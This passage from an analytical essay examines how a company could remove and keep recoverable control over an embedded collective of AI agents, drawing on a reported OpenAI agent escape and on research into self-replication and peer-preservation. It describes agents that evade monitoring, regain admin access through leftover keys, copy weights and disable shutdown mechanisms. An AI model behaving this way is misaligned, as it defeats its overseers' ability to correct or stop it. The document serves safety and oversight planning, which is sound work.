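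The criticism is fair about the missing brakes. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly give reasons why people might fail. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. His own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, where earlier choices make later ones harder to reverse. If protesters persuaded the grid company to drop its collective in the first year, the company could do so with little trouble. If they succeeded only after the operators had left, the company would first have to find people who could run the grid.

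## Why is an embedded collective hard to remove?

To remove a collective, the company has to find people who can run the grid and close off the ways the collective could return, which takes more than switching off 501 agents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses from cases where they could not regain it at all. A host should be able to remove a collective that runs only on its own machines, but how much it loses in doing so depends on what the agents have left behind and how badly it needs them.

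### What has to go

| Part of the collective | What the company has to do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | Stop every agent, including any that the agents started themselves | One surviving agent restarts others |
| Weights | Lock or delete every copy of the model | Someone, or some agent, starts new instances |
| Accounts and credentials | Cancel passwords and digital passes, and replace the keys that produce them | A new agent logs in as an administrator |
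| Stored messages and tools | Find and clear the notes and programs that agents left | New agents take up the old project |
| Habits in later models | Retrain or retire models that learned from the collective's work | The replacement behaves in the same way |

Each part can help restore the others. Suppose the company stops every agent, buys a different model and gives the new agents the old log. The log still contains the instruction to record an outage only after five minutes, and the new agents may follow it as an established rule. If the company wipes the log but keeps the old model and the monthly score, the agents have the same reason as before to invent such a rule.

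The company can't do all of this alone, because the weights belong to a supplier that runs the same model for other customers. The supplier is unlikely to delete them over one customer's problem. If it has trained its next model on records of the collective's work, the replacement the company buys might have the same habits.

A search is also unlikely to find everything the agents left unless it is almost certain to find each item. Suppose they left 500 accounts, files and programs, and the company has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one. It would miss five on average, and would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of finding them all. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance of finding each one.

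Most remnants are harmless by themselves. A forgotten note does nothing until an agent reads it, and an old password has no use at a company that no longer runs agents. A host that gives up agents altogether can therefore miss many remnants with little risk. But a company that depends on agents will want to replace the collective with another one, which is much harder.

### How OpenAI cleaned up

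OpenAI was in that position in July 2026 because it wanted to keep testing agents. Its first clean-up dealt with the agents' access and messages. On 5 July, responders found that agents had created an administrator account, storage areas and add-on programs in the package store. They took the store offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. A rebuilt store, cut off from the old messages, came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

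That day, three attempts to reach the internet through the new store failed. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight an agent succeeded. By 16:01 on 8 July, less than 63 hours after the rebuild, agents had a new message board.

OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login that agents used for the old board, but the new board didn't need it. The fix had closed one route without changing the agents' tendency to look for others. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of the main model's training to 11 June, so the model had been training with the board in place for more than three weeks by the time OpenAI cleared it. The agents may not have needed that experience, though, since those in May had started without an earlier board to learn from.

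On 19 July, in a separate test, agents on a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the store. It included a signing key, the secret that a system uses to mark its digital passes as genuine. Anyone with the key can make new passes, so cancelling the old ones achieves little. OpenAI notes that these agents therefore did not need to keep a hidden program running. The later agents could benefit from the earlier agents' work without sharing a model with them or running at the same time.

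An alarm went off at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of one of the underlying machines and created another administrator account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets included sensor credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Responders deleted the new account eight hours after an agent created it.

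The second clean-up went much further. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test, removed the agents' accounts and message areas, and ended six workloads that agents had started. It began to rebuild the affected clusters of machines and eventually removed the package store from that environment. Some of the material was outside the company, in an account on another firm's service.

By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that had been handling a little traffic. OpenAI does not suggest that agents had hidden the checkpoint, so staff more likely missed it because their inventory was incomplete.

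OpenAI had nearly every advantage, since it owned the machines and the weights and no customer relied on the agents. Still, ten days passed between the alarm and the discovery of the last checkpoint. Much of the earlier delay came from OpenAI not seeing what was happening. Axios reports that an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in May, two months before the clean-up ended.

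### What happened to Conficker and Emotet

Removing an embedded collective is similar to taking down a botnet, which police and security companies have long experience of doing. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with a program that lets them control the machines. Older botnets did not use AI, but like collectives, they had many members and could recover from losing some of them.

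Conficker began to spread between Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions. Each copy generated a list of 250 internet addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. The makers could send instructions by registering just one of these addresses, so a coalition of companies and researchers tried to register or block them all in advance. A later version raised the number to 50,000 a day, spread over about 110 address endings such as .com, and the coalition needed help from the organisations that manage those endings. The blocking largely cut the makers off from their network, although some copies could still pass updates directly to one another. Owners still had to remove Conficker from their own computers, and Microsoft was still finding it on about 1.7 million machines at the end of 2011.

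In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. The authorities used Emotet's own update channel to send out a file that deleted the program from infected machines on 25 April. But somebody still had the code, and Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, was found installing a new version on computers that it controlled.

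Central control made Emotet easier to clean up, because whoever controlled its servers could send orders to every copy. A collective with a controller may have the same weakness, if its members obey an order to shut down. A language model is also much harder to hide than a small program that runs on any office computer. But nobody depended on Conficker or Emotet, whereas people removing a collective that runs a power grid would have to keep the grid working while they removed it.

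### Can models copy themselves to other machines?

OpenAI could lock the weights away because it controlled where they were stored. This would not have been enough if agents had already copied them elsewhere. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model ordinarily can't read its own weights. But an agent with access to the file that holds them can copy it and start a new instance. Most of the paper's experiments use tiny models that learn to produce a program for training their own offspring, so they demonstrate a principle more than a present danger.

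In September 2025, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025), a test of self-replication, still found significant obstacles to making copies that persist, including models' difficulty keeping track of context. Eight months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reported much more success with agents instructed to break into a practice server, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy.

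| Model running the agent | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33 per cent |

These rates leave out runs in which the agent refused. If refusals are counted, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 15 per cent of runs. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Only the Qwen agents reproduced themselves. The best of these, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

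The practice servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the agents were given its address. The servers also had the powerful chips needed to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They measured only whether agents could copy themselves when asked. In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute saw no model try to copy itself unprompted, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

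A simple model shows how much the supply of servers matters. Suppose each copy finds *k* suitable servers and succeeds on each with probability *p*, while defenders remove a share *d* of the new copies before they can spread further. Each copy then leads on average to

*R* = *k* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

further copies that can spread, and the population eventually dies out if *R* is below 1. With ten servers per copy and a 6 per cent success rate, it dies out without any defenders. At 33 per cent, defenders have to remove more than 70 per cent of new copies in time, and at 81 per cent, more than 88 per cent. But if a copy finds fewer than one suitable server on average, the population dies out however skilled the agents are.

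Defenders may have little time to act before an embedded collective copies itself. In the experiments, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

### If copies spread around the world

Governments would have few good options if a dangerous model spread widely. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case, in which an AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

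One way to remove an embedded collective is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Data centres might still survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold. The pulses might also destroy the power grid, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for an attack.

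Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. However, Vermeer doubts that a shutdown could be complete, because the network has so many alternative routes. It would also severely disrupt essential services. His third option is to use specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one. This would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work, and people might lose control of the specialised AI as well.

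Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. His preliminary analysis deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those are the obvious measures to use against a collective that stays with its host, so his pessimism does not apply to the grid company.

People also need to know whose agents they are dealing with before they can act. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their key needs was to attribute the attack. The July attack posed the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same incident separately until they compared the stolen passwords.

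### Would other agents help with the removal?

An AI that hunts other AIs has to be willing to shut them down, and so does an ordinary agent that helps a company remove its collective. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), the study that also found the inflated reviews, tested this willingness in eight models. The researchers gave each model a routine job, such as clearing files from a server, that would lead to another model's shutdown or deletion if done properly. All eight sometimes protected the other model, though nobody had told them to.

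Fortune reports the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the records showed it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31 per cent of the time when another model was present and 1 per cent when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal.

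A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, supports the general finding more than the exact figures. It tested five of the models, with 50 runs per condition, and in most scenarios they again protected trusted partners more than others. But the results for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7 per cent, differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the original team reran that model, they also got different results, possibly because Google had updated it.

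The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who faced dismissal. The four models in this test protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs, although a company trying to remove its collective would face the same sabotage whatever the models' motive.

Nobody has established why models try to save themselves or protect their peers. Google DeepMind found that models' attempts to save themselves almost disappeared when the prompt did not stress the importance of reaching a goal. But Dawn Song, who led the original study of peer protection, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not include that emphasis. The experiments were set in a fictional company and concerned one model's fate at a time, so they don't show how hundreds of agents would respond to an order to dismantle their own collective. They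 are still a reason for the grid company to check an AI assistant's report that it has deleted everything.

### Switching off the grid collective

The company has to choose the order of the shutdown carefully because the agents control live equipment. If it stops the controller first, 500 agents may carry on with their last instructions without a controller to set priorities. If it stops the monitoring agents first, the controller can still operate switches but no longer receives current readings. Cancelling every password at once would lock out all the agents, including one that is halfway through routing power around an overloaded line.

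Starting with the equipment is safer for customers. Operators take over one substation at a time, the company cuts the collective's access to it, and the company stops the agents only when nothing depends on them. But a handover that takes weeks gives the collective warning, and agents could use that time to create spare accounts or produce forecasts that make manual operation look reckless. OpenAI's agents did a good deal in the five and a half hours between the alarm and the first attempts to stop them, even though nobody had told them a shutdown was coming.

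Manual operation can work. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening switches at three electricity companies. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends investing in this kind of "analogue redundancy" to limit the damage a rogue military AI could do.

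The invented grid company would struggle to find enough operators to run the grid manually. Suppose this requires eight people on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours and each person works 40 of them, so the company needs 34 operators. The 14 who remained after ten years in the earlier example could keep only three of the eight posts filled.

Removing the collective would also do harm. If the removal left four million people without power for six hours each, they would lose 24 million person-hours of supply. Suppose they lose two hours each per year, or 8 million person-hours in total, to outages that the collective hides. Preventing those outages would take three years to make up for the removal. If each attempt had only an even chance of getting rid of the collective for good, the company would need two attempts on average, and making up for them would take six years. With a one in a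 hundred chance, it would take 300 years. Removal may therefore do so much harm that no company would try it, even if it is possible in principle.

The company could avoid some of that harm by waiting for mild weather, when demand is low, and warning hospitals to test their generators. But it could wait only if the collective were doing damage slowly. If the agents were about to black out the region, the company would have to act at once, with whatever staff it had.

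The best reason for optimism is that large models need scarce, expensive hardware, mostly in data centres whose owners can cut the power. The July collective had no computers of its own to move to, and OpenAI shut it down within weeks. This is a strong reason to expect that a collective trying to survive by escaping would fail, though it will weaken as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B already runs on a single data-centre chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

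Scarce hardware protects the grid company less, because the company's collective doesn't need to escape. The company provides the machines and pays for the electricity, and can turn the machines off whenever it is prepared to run the grid without them. OpenAI's choice on 20 July was easier because it only had to give up a test.

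## How can delegated control be kept recoverable?

The grid company can take back control only if it prepares while the collective is still working well. Most of the preparation concerns how the company is organised, including who tests the agents, who renews their authority and who can run the grid without them.

### Correcting a member and correcting the group

Suppose the company shuts down a monitoring agent because it logs outages five minutes late. The agent doesn't resist, but the controller notices that readings from twelve substations have stopped, treats this as a crash and starts a new instance. The new agent reads the old one's notes and goes on logging outages late, so the group has undone the company's correction.

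This can happen without any hidden motive. Engineers want a collective to survive the loss of members, because agents often crash or lose their connection. From inside the group, an agent that people have removed looks much like one that has crashed. If the company removed 60 agents over a day and the controller replaced each within an hour, only two or three would be missing at any moment.

A single agent accepts correction if it lets authorised people stop it or change its instructions, while a group does so if it drops an aim or method when people tell it to and does not return to it later. Neither implies the other. For example, a group could drop a method even if one member kept using it, as long as the others stopped working with that member.

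To help the collective tell a removal from a crash, the company can record each removed agent's role and the forbidden method in a register that agents can read but not change. The software that restarts agents then has to check the register first. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want overseers to be able to stop a distributed job as well as a single agent, which requires a reliable record of every task that an agent has passed to others. They also want a safe way to resume if the stop was a mistake.

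The drawback is slower recovery from real failures, because a wrong entry in the register could leave twelve substations unwatched until someone corrects it. The register also doesn't cover work that members pass on informally, as the July agents did through notes on their board. The company can only find out whether its collective accepts correction by trying to correct it.

### Testing the collective as a unit

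Testing the whole collective requires a simulated grid, all 501 agents and a copy of the real log, because a new collective with an empty log has no old habits to give up. Four tests would cover much of what can go wrong.

| What the company does | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|
| Removes an agent and forbids its method | The method reappears under another agent |
| Changes an instruction halfway through a job | Some members keep following the old one |
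| Sets a target that no honest method can reach | The log shows that the group reached it |
| Orders the group to hand over a substation | Members stall, or keep a way back in |

Such tests take a lot of computing. To be 95 per cent confident that the collective fails a test less than one time in a hundred, the company needs 299 trials in a row without a failure. If each trial simulates one day, that takes about 150,000 agent-days, roughly 500 times as much as the same test of a single agent. The company would have to start again if it adopted a new model or a new voting rule.

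*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that high-risk sectors may require this kind of trial in a sealed environment before agents act on real systems, while low-risk sectors may not. A power grid is clearly high-risk. But agents that suspect a test may behave better than usual, and a capable group might learn the alarm thresholds and stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. They also recommend monitoring a working collective for sudden jumps in ability and for clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

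### Authority that runs out

The grid manager in the earlier example let each exemption from checking stay in force because nobody objected. If every exemption had come with an end date, each would have lapsed unless somebody made a case for keeping it. The one for the heatwave, for example, would have been due to end in autumn.

Adding an end date to the revocable mandates that Ferreira proposes would make authority expire even if the company doesn't notice a problem. But a grid has to keep running when a manager forgets to renew a mandate, so authority that lapses should drop by one level, for example from acting without review to acting unless vetoed.

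If the company renewed 20 types of decision four times a year and spent two working days on each, the reviews would take 160 days of skilled work a year. They could also become another formality, particularly if the collective supplied the figures. End dates are most useful in the early years, when it is still easy to refuse renewal.

### A different model in the checking role

In the same example, checking all 2,000 daily actions took operators 67 hours. Suppose a checking model reads them instead, missing one bad action in five and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the good ones. Adding a second checker with the same error rates but independent mistakes would cut the share of bad actions that go undetected from 20 to 4 per cent. Together the checkers would wrongly flag about 79 actions a day, which an operator could review in a little over two and a half hours. But if both checkers run on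 the same model, the second may miss exactly the same bad actions as the first.

OpenAI's coding tool Codex already has a mode in which another model reviews any action that needs special permission, and then blocks it or asks the user. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every July transcript the company tested in preliminary experiments. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and a group may need only one dangerous action to get through.

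A different model may still side with the agents it checks, as the Berkeley study of inflated reviews suggests. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the checkers out of the collective's log and by not scoring them on the same monthly results. It also has to run them where the collective's members can't reach them. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI disabled an internal system that watched for misbehaviour (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). Besides dealing with false alarms, the company has to pay for a second supplier and the checkers' computing.

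### People who can take over

The company needs 34 operators to run the grid by hand around the clock, and they will keep their skills only if they use them. It could have them run one part of the network without the collective each month, in mild weather. If each drill had a 1 per cent chance of cutting off 200,000 people for two hours, customers would lose an average of 48,000 person-hours of supply a year. In the earlier calculation, removing the collective without rehearsal lost them 24 million, as much as 500 years of drills would. The operators' wages would be a much larger expense than the outages.

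Drills also show whether the off-switch works. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past a filter and consulted a chatbot on the internet. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that staff expected, which a drill would have tested, did not happen. This caused confusion and delay, and the run went on for about two and a half hours.

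A collective can learn from drills too, including when to expect them. If the company always takes over the same substation on the first Monday of the month, good behaviour on that day is weak evidence of how the collective would respond to an unexpected takeover.

### Someone who answers for the whole

A company that splits responsibility for a collective among an engineering team, a security team and a supplier can easily fail to see what the collective is doing as a whole, as OpenAI did before the July attack. One remedy is to make one manager answerable for the whole collective and let that manager cut its access without asking the board first. Ferreira goes further, arguing that every agent, even one that acts for nobody, should have an identifiable owner with the power to stop it. Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent an unforgeable digital identity tied to its legal owner, and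 extend this to any agents it helps create.

A manager who fears blame will tend to delay a shutdown, because a needless one makes the news the same evening, while a collective that hides outages may go undetected for years. A named manager can also become a scapegoat for the board's decisions. The company has to protect the manager from punishment for honest false alarms and accept the losses they will sometimes cause.

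OpenAI now uses a rule that addresses part of this problem. If responders to the most severe alerts cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so they don't need courage to stop it when they are unsure. The grid company could use the same rule only if its operators were ready to take over within those 30 minutes.

### What OpenAI changed after July

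The 30-minute rule is part of a larger programme that OpenAI set out in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in its technical report. High-risk code must now run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw should no longer let an agent out. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing that involves tools. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may stop a run or approve its restart. It is also building tools that can halt all tests or all agents of a given type at once.

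Better monitoring might well have prevented the attack. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new system, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But by then the company knew what it was looking for, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to spot. The response could also still be too slow for some dangers. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and then gives them another 30 to decide, while agents in the self-replication experiments needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a working copy.

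In training, OpenAI now also rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping, which addresses the impossible exercises behind the July attack. New training environments are meant to teach models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. In an example OpenAI gives, one July agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead.

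To make these changes, OpenAI paused some training, held back its largest planned run and moved staff from other work. The September incident led to another pause of 11 days. By November it was monitoring models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A grid company could not stop for 11 days to improve its controls, so it would need them in place before putting a collective in charge.

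### Should agents be able to talk to one another?

OpenAI's first defence is to keep agents apart unless they are meant to work together. Agents that can't exchange messages can't share passwords, recruit volunteers or spread a trick. Tomašev and colleagues support a milder form, in which agents with different jobs can reach one another only through a slow, monitored gateway. For instance, an agent that runs code could not directly ask another to fetch data.

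Google DeepMind's researchers argue from their experiment with 100 mathematical agents that depriving agents of legitimate channels only encourages them to set up hidden ones. They would instead give agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit, along with rules for the group to govern itself, such as penalties that increase with each offence. The Indian Express quotes their view that the real choice is between groups that form by accident in unwatched side-channels and groups that people design with governance in mind.

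The July attack supports their first point, since OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and they built a message board anyway. Their own experiment is weaker support for the second, because nobody was reading the complaints that objectors sent through the official channel. All the agents in that run had open channels, so it can't show whether isolated agents would have done better or worse. Based on its training records, OpenAI believes its models learned to improvise channels by generalising from an official collaboration tool. If so, legitimate channels may themselves teach agents to look for others.

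AI agents can sometimes coordinate without leaving any messages to inspect. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, just by watching the market. Neither isolating agents nor keeping their communication channel open would catch this, so a company also has to look at results, for example by asking why two supposedly independent buying agents always bid the same amount.

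Whether agents should be allowed to communicate seems to depend on their job. Agents that sit separate exams have no need to talk, so isolating them does little harm and any message between them is a warning sign. The grid agents must share information to do their work, so DeepMind's argument is stronger for them. But a readable channel protects the company only if somebody reads it, and its staff could read only a fraction of what 500 agents write. The company would have to either limit the agents' messages and lose some of their teamwork, or leave most of the reading to the checking models.

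### Rules borrowed from markets

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned with a larger collective than one company's. They think general intelligence on a human level may first appear in a network of specialised agents that buy and sell services from one another, with no single agent that has it. People would then have to govern something more like an economy than a machine, and the researchers propose to borrow the tools that governments use on markets:

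- Before it takes on a risky job, an agent pays a deposit, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or carelessly.
- Automatic circuit breakers slow or halt trading between agents when activity surges or one group takes an unusual share of the computing power.
- Agents pay for the harm they do to shared resources. One that fills a common database with near-copies of existing entries, for example, pays a higher fee for each new one.
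- Nobody may build up too much power, and groups that seem to seek it face extra inspections.

The researchers see one advantage of a collective over a single powerful AI, which is that people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than they can read what goes on inside one model. This holds only for transactions in the official market, and the July agents conducted theirs elsewhere.

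Deposits and fees also assume that the agents, or their owners, have separate interests. A deposit works like the penalty *F* in the calculation about honest buying agents, and it deters only a party that would be worse off without the money. All 500 grid agents belong to one company and share one score, so a fine would just move money within the company. Deposits and fees make more sense between companies, such as when the grid's agents buy reserve power from a supplier's agents.

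Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win customers. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified ones. They also warn that a powerful company or the collective itself might target whoever runs the identity register and the circuit breakers, take control of these systems and use them against everyone else. They report no experiments and acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed.

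### Investigators from outside

A host investigating its own collective has reasons to stop early. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary posted on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's summary says early signals should have triggered an earlier response, while the full report says only that they could have.

METR wants AI companies to log all incidents in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It had documented 44 such incidents in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigation should establish what the agents did, whether instances colluded and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It should then trace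 the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses that cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a precedent in aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect near-misses as well as accidents.

For this, METR says, investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data and the ability to run the models. Wijk and colleagues had only part of that in August. They could not run the main July model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible step in the clean-up, but it kept the investigators from testing how the model would behave in other situations. A host could avoid this conflict by keeping one copy in a sealed facility for investigators, though it would have to guard that copy too.

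OpenAI's power to redact *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* is a good argument for settling the terms of access before an incident. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that this power meant the report was not independent at all, which goes too far given how much unflattering detail it contains. The main difficulties are time and secrecy. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. If a grid collective were still operating, the company would have to decide what authority to leave it in the meantime.

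### What the law can reach

After the July attack, American officials used general powers to question OpenAI, the company behind the agents. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear who is guilty when agents break into a computer. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law depends on a person knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

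Tomašev and colleagues think legislators could make a collective of agents liable as a single entity, as they already do with companies. The paper also proposes compulsory standards and insurance. If insurers charged more for a collective without a tested off-switch, or refused to cover it, the grid company would have a reason to maintain the switch even in years when nothing went wrong. Insurers would need incident data to set such prices, which is another reason to collect it.

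The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains duties that fit the grid company fairly well, although the EU is still phasing them in. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the electricity supply. Developers must design such a system so that people can stop it in a safe state, and the organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a supplier sold the 501 agents as one product, these duties would presumably apply to the collective. They are harder to apply to a collective that forms by itself among agents from several companies, because no developer designed it and no single organisation put it into use.
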